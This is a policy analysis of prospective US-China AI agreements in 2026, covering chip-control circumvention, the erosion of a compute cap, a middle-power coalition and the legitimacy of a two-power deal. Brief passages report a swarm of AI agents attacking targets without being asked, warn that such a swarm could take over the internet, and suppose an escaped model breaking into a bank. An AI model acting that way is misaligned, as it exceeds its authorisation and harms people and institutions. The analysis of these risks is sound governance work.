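Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the pact imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Reports of the pact also mention no limit on what the signatories may build and no promise to consult them about China. If it works, it will make circumvention harder because ten governments will be watching the same technology, but it does little about breakout. Two of the most important suppliers were missing from the first ten signatories. Taiwan did not sign, and the Netherlands was expected to join a week later with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

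*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes the declaration's signatories as an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. A Chinese negotiator who takes that view would be unlikely to accept a cap that bound American companies but left the other nine signatories free.

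### Data centres abroad and models anyone can download

Circumvention is already a problem, though so far it concerns American export controls rather than a deal. South-east Asia had become a favoured place for Chinese AI developers to rent the Nvidia chips they cannot buy. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November gives cloud companies 90 days to obtain licences showing that no restricted customer is using their machines. Nvidia responded by telling manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported, as summarised in seldon.report's *26 November 2026* (2026). Banks have held back about $500 million in credit from a Singapore company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Commerce Department also blacklisted seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand,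 including Megaspeed, according to a Caixin report in seldon.report's *24 November 2026* (2026).

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration and lost its server shipments within about ten days. The American government evidently sees it as both a security partner and a place where Chinese companies get round the rules. Many allies could be in the same position under a US-China cap, facing scrutiny from both governments. Chinese officials would want to know what ran in American data centres in Europe, Japan and the Gulf as much as American officials want to know what runs in Malaysia.

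Open-weight models are harder to deal with. The *weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and train it further. Most Chinese models are published with their weights. A developer in a third country can improve a published model with far less computing power than it would need to train one from scratch. The download does not pass through customs, and governments cannot recall the file. Every strong model that the parties continued to publish would therefore weaken a cap on training, so the two governments would have to decide what their companies may release as well as what they may train. For China, restricting releases would mean giving up much of what makes its models attractive abroad.

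### What happens to a cap of five units

If the world's frontier computing power is 100 units, The Economist's figure suggests that 90 are in the United States and China and 10 are elsewhere. Suppose the two governments agree that no training run may use more than 5 units for three months. If the outsiders pooled all 10 of their units in a single run, they would use twice the cap.

Outsiders could not easily pool all these machines, because they would have to link data centres in a dozen countries and stop the machines' other work, including serving customers. Many of the machines also belong to American companies, which would answer to Washington. Half the machines would be enough to reach the cap, and a quarter, a more plausible share, would reach half of it. For the first few months, then, a cap at this level is safer than it looks from the raw total.

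Better algorithms quickly reduce the computing power an outsider needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the same result takes about a sixth of the computing power twelve months later. An outsider with a sixth of the capped compute, about 0.83 units, could therefore match today's capped level within a year.

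| Units needed to match today's 5-unit run | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency improves sixfold a year | 5 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Efficiency improves threefold a year | 5 | 1.67 | 0.56 |

Japan's planned Noetra cluster could perform roughly 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. If the cap were 10²⁸, that would be a tenth of the cap, and at the sixfold annual rate the cluster would reach today's capped level in about 15 months.

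This rests on several assumptions. The gains must continue under the deal, although a limit on experiments might slow them, and a limit on training runs alone might push researchers to look harder for them. They must work as well in small runs as in large ones. Outsiders must also learn of them promptly, even though leading companies keep their best methods secret. The table includes the threefold row because an outsider may pick up only part of the progress. Finally, the outsider needs engineers and data, which take time to acquire even with enough money.

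An outsider that reaches today's capped level a year from now has not broken out either, because the parties' algorithms improve too. By then a 5-unit run in California would do what 30 units do now, and the outsider would still be six times behind. If the cap is only meant to stop the two governments from racing ahead of each other, an outsider a year behind is no threat. If it is meant to keep some dangerous ability from existing anywhere, it has failed once the first outsider reaches that ability. The two governments would also have to cut the cap sixfold every year just to hold the permitted ability steady. After two years the cap would be 0.14 units, and the outsiders' 10 units would be about 70 times as much.

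An escalator clause would not help with that second purpose, because it lets the parties raise their own limits when an outsider exceeds them. It would suit the first purpose better, but the parties would need warning of what the outsider was doing. Battleships took years to build in places where foreign attachés could look for them, whereas a training run takes months inside a building that may be used for something else. The parties would do better to watch for large deliveries of chips.

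### A coalition against superintelligence

Some AI safety campaigners want the middle powers to force a deal rather than wait for one. They think a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. That leaves what they call a vassal's wager, in which a middle power allies with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will keep control of the technology and respect its ally's sovereignty afterwards. Their draft agreement would instead join middle powers in a coalition that deters every country, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence.

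Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. Penalties would grow as an outsider moved into more dangerous research, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. Members would impose each step together so that none faced retaliation alone. In the extreme case, the coalition would treat the research as tantamount to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The draft leaves inspection to a separate verification system, such as the one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants superintelligence banned. Superpowers could join at any time, and the drafters hope that once one did, the other would have to follow.

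The agreement would take effect when its members had 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia could meet the first condition, as they have more than a quarter of world output, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people. To meet the second, the coalition would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria. India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia have all just signed a supply-chain pact with the United States.

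Critics mainly argue that an American or Chinese government that expected superintelligence in two to five years might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. They add that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make early defection attractive. The drafters concede both points in part. They suggest heavy penalties for members that leave, and argue that a government convinced its state could disappear would be hard to win over with incentives. They admit that the agreement depends on acting early, because sanctions may not stop a superpower that thinks it is close to superintelligence.

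Verdier's history of the nuclear suppliers suggests that a chip embargo would be hard to maintain. The suppliers' group stopped working when some members saw a chance to sell in a market that others had left, and the first country to leave a chip embargo could win all the American and Chinese orders. The military part of the plan is even weaker. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, even though Israel faced no risk of nuclear retaliation from Iraq.

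## What would make a two-power deal legitimate

Even a deal that no outsider could upset might have no right to tell outsiders what to do. A deal is *legitimate* in the normative sense if it has a right to be obeyed, and in the sociological sense if governments and the public accept that it has one. Suppose the United States and China set a limit on AI training runs. If Japan kept to the limit only because its engineers agreed with the number, it would be taking good advice. The limit would have authority if Japan had reason to keep to it even when its engineers preferred a different number.

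The Munich Agreement of September 1938 was widely accepted, but Czechoslovakia had no duty to obey it. Germany, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany would annex Czechoslovakia's German-speaking borderlands. Two Czechoslovak officials waited in a hotel during the talks. Crowds cheered the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, on his return, and the House of Commons approved the agreement by 366 votes to 144. The Czechoslovak government gave in because nobody would defend the country. The agreement also didn't last, and German troops were in Prague within six months.

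The Antarctic Treaty is nearly the reverse. Twelve states signed it in December 1959 and kept decisions about the continent for countries that did substantial research there. In 1983 Malaysia persuaded the UN General Assembly to take up the issue of Antarctica, arguing that a small group of states should not manage a continent that belonged to everyone. The Assembly passed resolutions criticizing the arrangement for years afterwards. The treaty held, although many governments outside it did not accept its authority. Its members eased the dispute partly by admitting India and Brazil to the decision-making group in 1983 and China in 1985.

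### Treaty law and third parties

By default, international law protects outsiders, because a treaty binds no state without its consent. Lawyers call this rule *pacta tertiis*, after a Latin maxim that agreements neither harm nor help third parties. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies it to rights as well as duties. The next four articles cover how a state can consent and the one other way a treaty's rule can bind it, which is by becoming customary international law.

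A treaty can give an outside state a right more easily than a duty. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an outsider takes on a duty only if the parties meant the treaty to create one and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, a right also needs the outsider's assent, but the law presumes it unless the outsider objects. So if the United States and China signed a treaty promising to warn any country whose networks an escaped AI model had entered, Germany would have a right to the warning without doing anything. If the same treaty called on Germany to inspect its data centres, Germany would owe nothing until it agreed in writing. Under Article 37, the parties normally need the outsider's consent to change a duty it has accepted, and they also need its consent to withdraw a right if they meant the right to be irrevocable without it.

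Article 38 leaves open a slower route, in which a treaty's rule becomes binding on everyone as customary law. In a 1960s dispute over the North Sea seabed, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom bound West Germany to a rule in a convention it had signed but never ratified. The International Court of Justice rejected their case in 1969 by 11 votes to 6. The court required extensive practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affected, and evidence that states followed the rule because they thought the law required it. For a rule on AI chips, the specially affected states would surely include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the United States and China could not create such a custom by themselves.

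The United States and China could take their deal to the UN Security Council, which can impose duties on every UN member. In 2004 it required all countries to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Some governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the world. The United States and China both have permanent seats, but a resolution needs nine votes, and Britain, France and Russia can each veto it. Britain and France would therefore have more power at this stage than during the talks, from which they were excluded, but Japan, Germany and South Korea would not.

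None of this yet applies directly to the AI talks, mainly because the September statements on the AI incident channel are political commitments, not treaties. They create no legal duties even for Washington and Beijing. China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials treat much of it as customary law.

The law also does not address most of the harm to outsiders. The American order that cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models in June did not need any foreign government's consent, and a US-China agreement to restrict exports would not need the consent of other countries. Whether two governments would be justified in doing that to others is a question for political theory.

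### Bull on great powers

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, gave the best-known defence of letting a few states manage the affairs of many. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he argued that international order exists even without a world government, and that great powers help to keep it. They do so partly by managing their relations with each other to preserve the balance of power, control crises and contain wars. They also use their superiority over other states, for example by respecting each other's spheres of influence or by acting together. On this account, a state is a great power partly because of its military strength and partly because other states recognise it as having special rights and duties.

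Bull thought great powers could fill the role only while enough of the world's states clearly accepted it. He suggested they might keep that acceptance by avoiding conspicuously disorderly behavior and by not spelling out how unequal the arrangement is, since that provokes resentment. He also thought they should meet some of the demands for a fairer world and make room for second-rank powers.

The AI incident channel fits Bull's account well, because controlling crises between themselves is the clearest duty great powers owe to everyone. The rest of the American record in 2026 fits it less well. Bessent presented the channel as a matter between the world's first and second AI powers, a remark Bull would have advised against. The June order was disorderly because it gave allied governments no warning and no detailed reason. By 1980 Bull doubted that the United States and the Soviet Union still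 deserved the role of great powers, and he published an article about them titled *The Great Irresponsibles?*.

Bull's account is mainly about whether governments in fact accept an order, and the phrase "a large enough part" does not specify which governments must accept it, or how many. Two powers could win the support of sixty governments with aid and chips and ignore the rest. The resulting order would work, but it is not obvious that the ignored governments would have any obligation to comply with it.

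### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane call an institution legitimate if it has a right to rule, meaning a right to make rules and penalize those who break them. They do not think the consent of states is enough to make an institution legitimate, because many governments do not represent their people and refusing would often do weak states too much harm. They also reject worldwide democracy as a test, because no institution could currently pass it.

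Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy, an institution should have the ongoing consent of democratic states. It must not persistently violate basic human rights, and it must bring benefits that no feasible alternative would bring. It must broadly do what it professes to do, provide enough reliable information for outsiders to check all of this, and be open to revising its goals when critics have a good case. Buchanan and Keohane do not ask for perfect justice, since people need working institutions long before they agree on what justice requires.

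These criteria are meant for institutions that rule, so they barely apply to the incident channel. They would apply to a larger deal in which the two governments capped AI development and pressed other countries to respect the cap. China's consent would not count toward the democratic part of the test, and the United States is one democracy among many, so the consent of countries like India, Japan, Brazil and Germany would matter a great deal.

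Whether the deal brought enough benefit would depend on the alternative. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a summit in Barbados in November that power was moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons". If the realistic alternative to a US-China cap is that a few companies decide how fast to go, the cap passes this part of the test fairly easily, because those companies answer to even fewer people. If the alternative is a framework that all the UN's members could agree on within a year or two, leaving them out is harder to justify. But Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so such a framework would have to start without the leading AI power.

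A deal might also fail because it does something other than what its makers claim. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called in an essay for the leading developers to slow down together. García Herrero points out that the essay also calls for tighter export controls, meant to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". Chinese commentators likewise suspect Washington of trying to preserve its lead. According to Asia Times, Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, told readers that the United States was using the talks to lock other nations into permanent disadvantage. A cap that protected the leading developers' profits and did little for safety would fail Buchanan and Keohane's test even if every government signed it.

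The weakest point at present is the lack of public information, since outsiders need to see a deal's terms to judge it. The American benchmark for frontier models is secret, and the accounts of the Shenzhen agreement do not match.

### May two states set AI rules for everyone?

Critics of a two-power deal rarely set out their argument in full. It has roughly this form:

1. A rule has a right to be obeyed only by people who had some say in making it, usually through their government.
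2. A US-China deal on frontier AI would make rules for people in every country.
3. People outside the two countries would have no say in the deal.
4. So the deal would have no right to be obeyed outside the United States and China, where about four-fifths of the world's people live.

The usual reply to countries that demand a say is that the danger is shared. Amodei told the UN Security Council on 23 September that "no leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone", and proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that this proposal was close to the alert channel Bessent was offering China that week. An engineered disease would kill people in Nairobi as readily as in New York, so Kenya has good reason to respect such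 a ban even if other countries drafted it without consulting it.

This argument works for rules that burden outsiders little and that almost nobody would reject, but it is much weaker for a cap on training. Everyone may share the danger and still disagree about who should bear the burden of avoiding it, and a cap that froze today's ranking would hurt American companies less than Japanese ones. Governments may also reasonably weigh the risk differently. A country with few doctors could accept more danger than the United States would in return for getting medical AI sooner. Negotiators who spend a year on a deal also have time to ask outsiders for their consent, unlike someone rescuing a drowning man.

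Others reply that only the United States and China can act, because they hold most of the capability. Their share of the world's computing power does give them a special responsibility for the danger, but not authority over other people. If two factories make most of the smoke in a valley, they should fit filters without waiting for the farmers to vote on it, but that doesn't give them the right to ban the farmers' stoves.

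The two countries' AI capability can also count against the legitimacy of their deal. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that control by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Hugging Face shares open models, so this view also serves its business. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which argued for extensive testing at the same meeting, sell closed models, and Roytburg observes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the standards they want.

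Some deals would limit only the United States and China. These require nothing of anyone else, and nobody in Tokyo has a right to insist that OpenAI train a larger model. The incident channel is of this kind, and so was Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. A mutual cap would begin that way too, although foreign customers would get weaker models than they would otherwise have had.

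A deal that limits only the US and China might not stay that way for long. Better algorithms would let other countries reach the cap, so keeping a dangerous ability out of the world would soon require limits on them too. The two governments would then start refusing chip licences or threatening sanctions, imposing rules on people who had no part in the deal. An honest negotiator would expect this from the start. The two governments' claim to be limiting only themselves is fully convincing only if the deal could survive with nobody else joining.

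Negotiators can change how much say outsiders have in a two-power deal. West Germany had no seat in the missile talks of the 1980s but got its own wording into NATO's position. Kenya and Indonesia have no comparable channel to either government, so consulting allies would leave most of the objection that outsiders have no say unanswered.

The opening premise is too strong. Few rules could meet it, since Californian companies must obey European rules that Californian voters had no part in making, and nobody can consult people not yet born. A more defensible version would require that outsiders be able to see a rule, contest it and get it changed. The argument would then still rule out a cap drafted in secret and enforced on others, but not an alert channel, a pair of self-imposed limits, or a text that two governments draft and others can amend before they join.

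### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as the hard case

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with identical drafts that the American and Soviet delegates presented in Geneva on 24 August 1967. Other governments then amended the text, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Some 191 states have joined, counting North Korea, which announced that it was leaving in 2003. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined.

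The terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are openly unequal. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (in practice the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, and every other member promises never to acquire any. In return, Article IV recognizes the other members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Article VI contains no timetable, and the treaty created no body to judge whether parties were keeping that commitment.

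The non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had one strong source of leverage, the vote on extending it after 25 years. They gave this up in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely in return for further promises on disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states have a duty to pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued the nuclear-armed states for failing in this duty. In 2016 the court dismissed the cases it heard without ruling on the merits, and it dismissed the one against Britain only by the president's casting vote.

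The world's stock of warheads has dropped from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, so Article VI is not an entirely empty promise. But most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, the nuclear powers now spend heavily on new weapons, and no treaty limits American or Russian long-range forces any more.

Austria, Mexico, South Africa and other non-nuclear states eventually stopped waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm and promoted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing, using or threatening to use them. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, none of them nuclear-armed. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join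 and would not accept that the ban contributed to customary law. In effect, they relied on the rule that a treaty doesn't bind states that haven't joined it, which also protects outsiders from a US-China deal.

None of the United States' NATO allies has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia. These allies accepted the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five countries to keep nuclear weapons, because American weapons protected them. West Germany also had written American interpretations of that treaty when it signed. Countries without such protection could rely only on Article VI, which commits the treaty's members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. An AI deal could split outsiders in much the same way, with allies accepting it in return for access to American models while other countries saw only the restrictions.

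The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has some claim to legitimacy because nearly every state consented to it, though the superpowers pushed some of them hard. It has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, as Coe and Vaynman found, and nobody has proposed a workable replacement. Even the governments behind the treaty banning nuclear weapons have stayed in it. India's objection that it amounts to nuclear apartheid is a strong criticism of its terms, but a weaker challenge to its authority over the states that accepted them. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, its worst failing is the gap between what the nuclear powers promised in Article VI and what they have done. Its legitimacy has probably declined since 1995 for that reason, although its membership has grown.

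A US-China text on AI could become legitimate the way the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did, if other governments could amend it before they signed and could refuse to renew it later. The power to refuse renewal matters more than the negotiators who extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995 seem to have thought. The two powers would also have to offer something in return, and a promise without dates is unlikely to satisfy governments that remember Article VI of the NPT, which set no deadline for nuclear disarmament.

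### Who claims authority over AI in 2026

Other governments have not waited for such a text. Several initiatives now claim some authority over AI, though most have little power to enforce anything.

| Initiative | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Discussion only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members by November | Cooperation and help for poorer countries |
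| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission by the next day | None; it asks for an institution |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies at first | Voluntary commitments |
| EU AI Act | 27 countries | Binding rules and fines |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Barbados that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world, according to allAfrica. Of the countries at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July, 111 had never taken part in any discussion on AI. On 23 November he called on governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next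 day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The appeal has wide sympathy but little institutional backing. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Buchanan and Keohane would also not accept the UN's universal membership as proof of legitimacy, because many member governments do not represent their people.

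China's World AI Cooperation Organization relies on the consent of those who join. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos were among the first 29 countries to sign its founding agreement, in Shanghai on 16 July, with Guterres present (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November the Foreign Ministry said there were 38 founding members and announced that China had ratified the agreement (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The organisation's stated aims are to widen access to AI and make it safe and fair, and none of them involves limiting what any member, including China, may build.

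Nine of the first 20 countries to sign the September call were from outside Europe or straddle Europe and Asia, among them Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Australia and Canada, though the call is often described as European and Norway and Finland head the list. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and the names. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds. Such an institution could give outsiders the say they lack in the US-China talks, but neither the US nor China signed the call, and France, Britain, Japan and South Korea were not on the first list.

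France had its own project, the Paris Call, which it signed with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard form. The text posted by the French government lists verification among the areas that need immediate results (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)), but the Canadian government's version leaves it out. The difference may be a drafting slip, but verification is also the hardest of these commitments to accept. The French group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

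By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government had signed. President Emmanuel Macron then argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they could sell in a market, which would turn a voluntary text into something close to a rule. The EU's AI Act already sets a similar condition, since developers anywhere in the world must follow it to sell in Europe. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate it and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. An elected parliament passed the Act, and few people dispute that Europe may decide what Europeans buy. But the EU has weakened its position by postponing the Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months.

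Smaller countries want the same control over their own markets. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, and that the company should pay if one of its systems hacked a Barbadian bank. She wants this to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados is a tiny market, and a company might choose not to sell there, so many countries would need to adopt the idea together.

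Many governments in the Global South worry about access to AI at least as much as safety. During the UN's consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own AI capacity first, while most others put safety first, Tanner and colleagues report. Libya's Mohamed al-Menfi told that meeting that AI could not be legitimate if African countries could not use it, and asked for an African role in writing the rules, according to GDN Online. Participants in Barbados proposed that governments, companies and charities pool AI chips by region so that every country could have a basic level of computing power.

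Pakistan's foreign minister stated the conflict most directly, warning the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reported. Pakistan is a founding member of China's organisation and built its nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it has long experience of both sides of that argument. Other governments prefer not to choose a side. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and China's organisation in July, and its president signed the September call.

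## Which arrangements suit which kind of AI deal

A US-China deal on AI could take three forms, from least to most ambitious. An *incident alert channel* would commit each government to warn the other about dangerous events. *Shared testing standards* would have both governments check new models for the same dangers, using comparable methods, before companies release them. A *verified cap* would forbid companies in both countries to develop models beyond some limit, and let each government check that the other was enforcing it. An alert channel would need nothing from allies such as Japan and Britain. Testing standards would change what companies and regulators in those countries have to do, and a cap would soon fail without the allies' help.

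### The alert channel

Allies need the warnings that two nuclear powers give each other in an emergency, though they can do without a say in whether the powers call each other. Nothing in the September statements requires the United States to pass those warnings on. A simple side guarantee would fill that gap. The United States could promise to tell an ally within a fixed time, say twelve hours, whenever an alert concerned systems in that ally's territory.

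A rule common among intelligence agencies could keep the United States from passing Chinese alerts to its allies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that agencies that share secrets commonly follow a "third party rule", under which the receiver may not pass information on without the supplier's permission. If the alert channel worked that way, an American official who learned from Beijing that a Chinese model had broken into a bank in Frankfurt would need Beijing's permission to call Berlin. The United States would therefore have to negotiate the right to forward alerts while the two sides are still writing the channel's rules. Chinese officials might report less if they expected twenty governments to read every alert, so a right to warn only the country at risk would probably be easier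 to get.

An ally's own cybersecurity agency is the other safeguard. It may detect an intrusion before diplomats hear of it, and it costs far less than training a model.

### Shared testing standards

In July, before the alert channel existed, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* for a modest technical exchange. Officials with expertise would meet regularly to compare how they test models for three kinds of danger: help with hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. They would also explain how each side reduces these risks. Neither side would adopt a test or hold back a model in return for the other agreeing to do the same.

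MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as their model. By their account, Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to announce it, since each already meant to keep humans in control. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow urgent contact between meetings, much as the alert channel now does. They would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any limit on China's open models from the talks, because Chinese officials would see pressure on open models as a way to hold back their industry. Others wanted the talks to achieve more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, hoped they would lead to constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI, and Triolo suggested that the two governments agree on red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think either goal would need a minimum of trust that does not yet exist.

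For an ally, this plan has an advantage that its proponents do not mention. If the negotiators trade nothing, they cannot trade away something that belongs to the ally, as Robert Kennedy did with Turkey's missiles. But an exchange of information binds nobody. Chinese officials could learn a good deal about American testing and change nothing, and a company in either country could still release a dangerous model.

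A shared standard would go further than MacCarthy and Schonander want, since they rule out even common norms for now. If the two governments agreed on one, companies would design their models to pass its tests, and it could become the world's standard in practice. The European Union already requires its own evaluations of large models, so it would face pressure to accept a result from a test Europeans had not helped write.

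Consultation suits this deal well because allied testers know things the negotiators need. The United States would be the only government in both the talks and the existing network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China, so it could carry drafts between them. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington and Beijing write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress, and that countries with national AI institutes develop guidelines and verification techniques together. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that other countries could join the bilateral exchange over time. But an ally that joined after the two powers had settled the methods would only have been informed of them, not consulted.

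The national programme that matters here is a testing institute, which a middle power can afford. But an institute can test only the models it can get, and in September the White House wanted American reviewers to see new models before Britain's institute did. Guaranteeing allied institutes each model on the same day as American reviewers would require little and would let allies check the standard for themselves.

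### Proposals for a cap

The recent proposals to slow AI down came from inside the industry. In July, by IFP's count, more than 1,300 employees of rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), and senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind.

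In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI development should slow down now, because AI had begun to help build its successors and, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would remove the legal obstacles. The democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He did not want training to stop, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

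Amodei's plan would include allied governments before China. But nearly all the leading companies in the democracies are American, so most allies could contribute little to the agreement between companies except their consent. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he also asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chip-making equipment and to crack down on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Those demands would affect the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates whether or not China signed anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) kept the demand for export controls, welcomed the alert channel, and outlined American legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement.

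*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to the September essay. Pachocki has also written that companies should coordinate to slow future development as needed, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, but OpenAI had not formally paused its own work.

A cap could limit either the computing power that goes into a model or what the finished model can do. The two powers would have to keep lowering a compute cap as algorithms improved, while a limit on ability could stay where it was. But inspectors can count chips without seeing a model, whereas measuring a model's ability requires access to it. Under a limit on ability, an ally without that access would have to trust both governments' word that they were complying.

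Neither government has taken up a cap. According to Stan, Beijing called Amodei's plan a Cold War script, and the Foreign Ministry also criticized it (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). Chinese officials called for cooperation and warned against fear-mongering and confrontation, while Trump played down the need for regulation and pointed to America's lead (ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026)). The export controls in Amodei's essay gave Chinese officials an easy reason to reject the rest. The Center for American Progress had urged the two governments to raise pacing at their September meeting, since others might not take the idea seriously until they did. At the meeting, the two governments agreed on the alert channel instead.

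On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei notes that the accord also favours steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so it was not a complete refusal.

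Karpf doubts that governments should let the AI industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. An ally could fairly have the same doubt about a cap that the leading companies drafted and the two leading governments signed.

### MIRI's draft agreement

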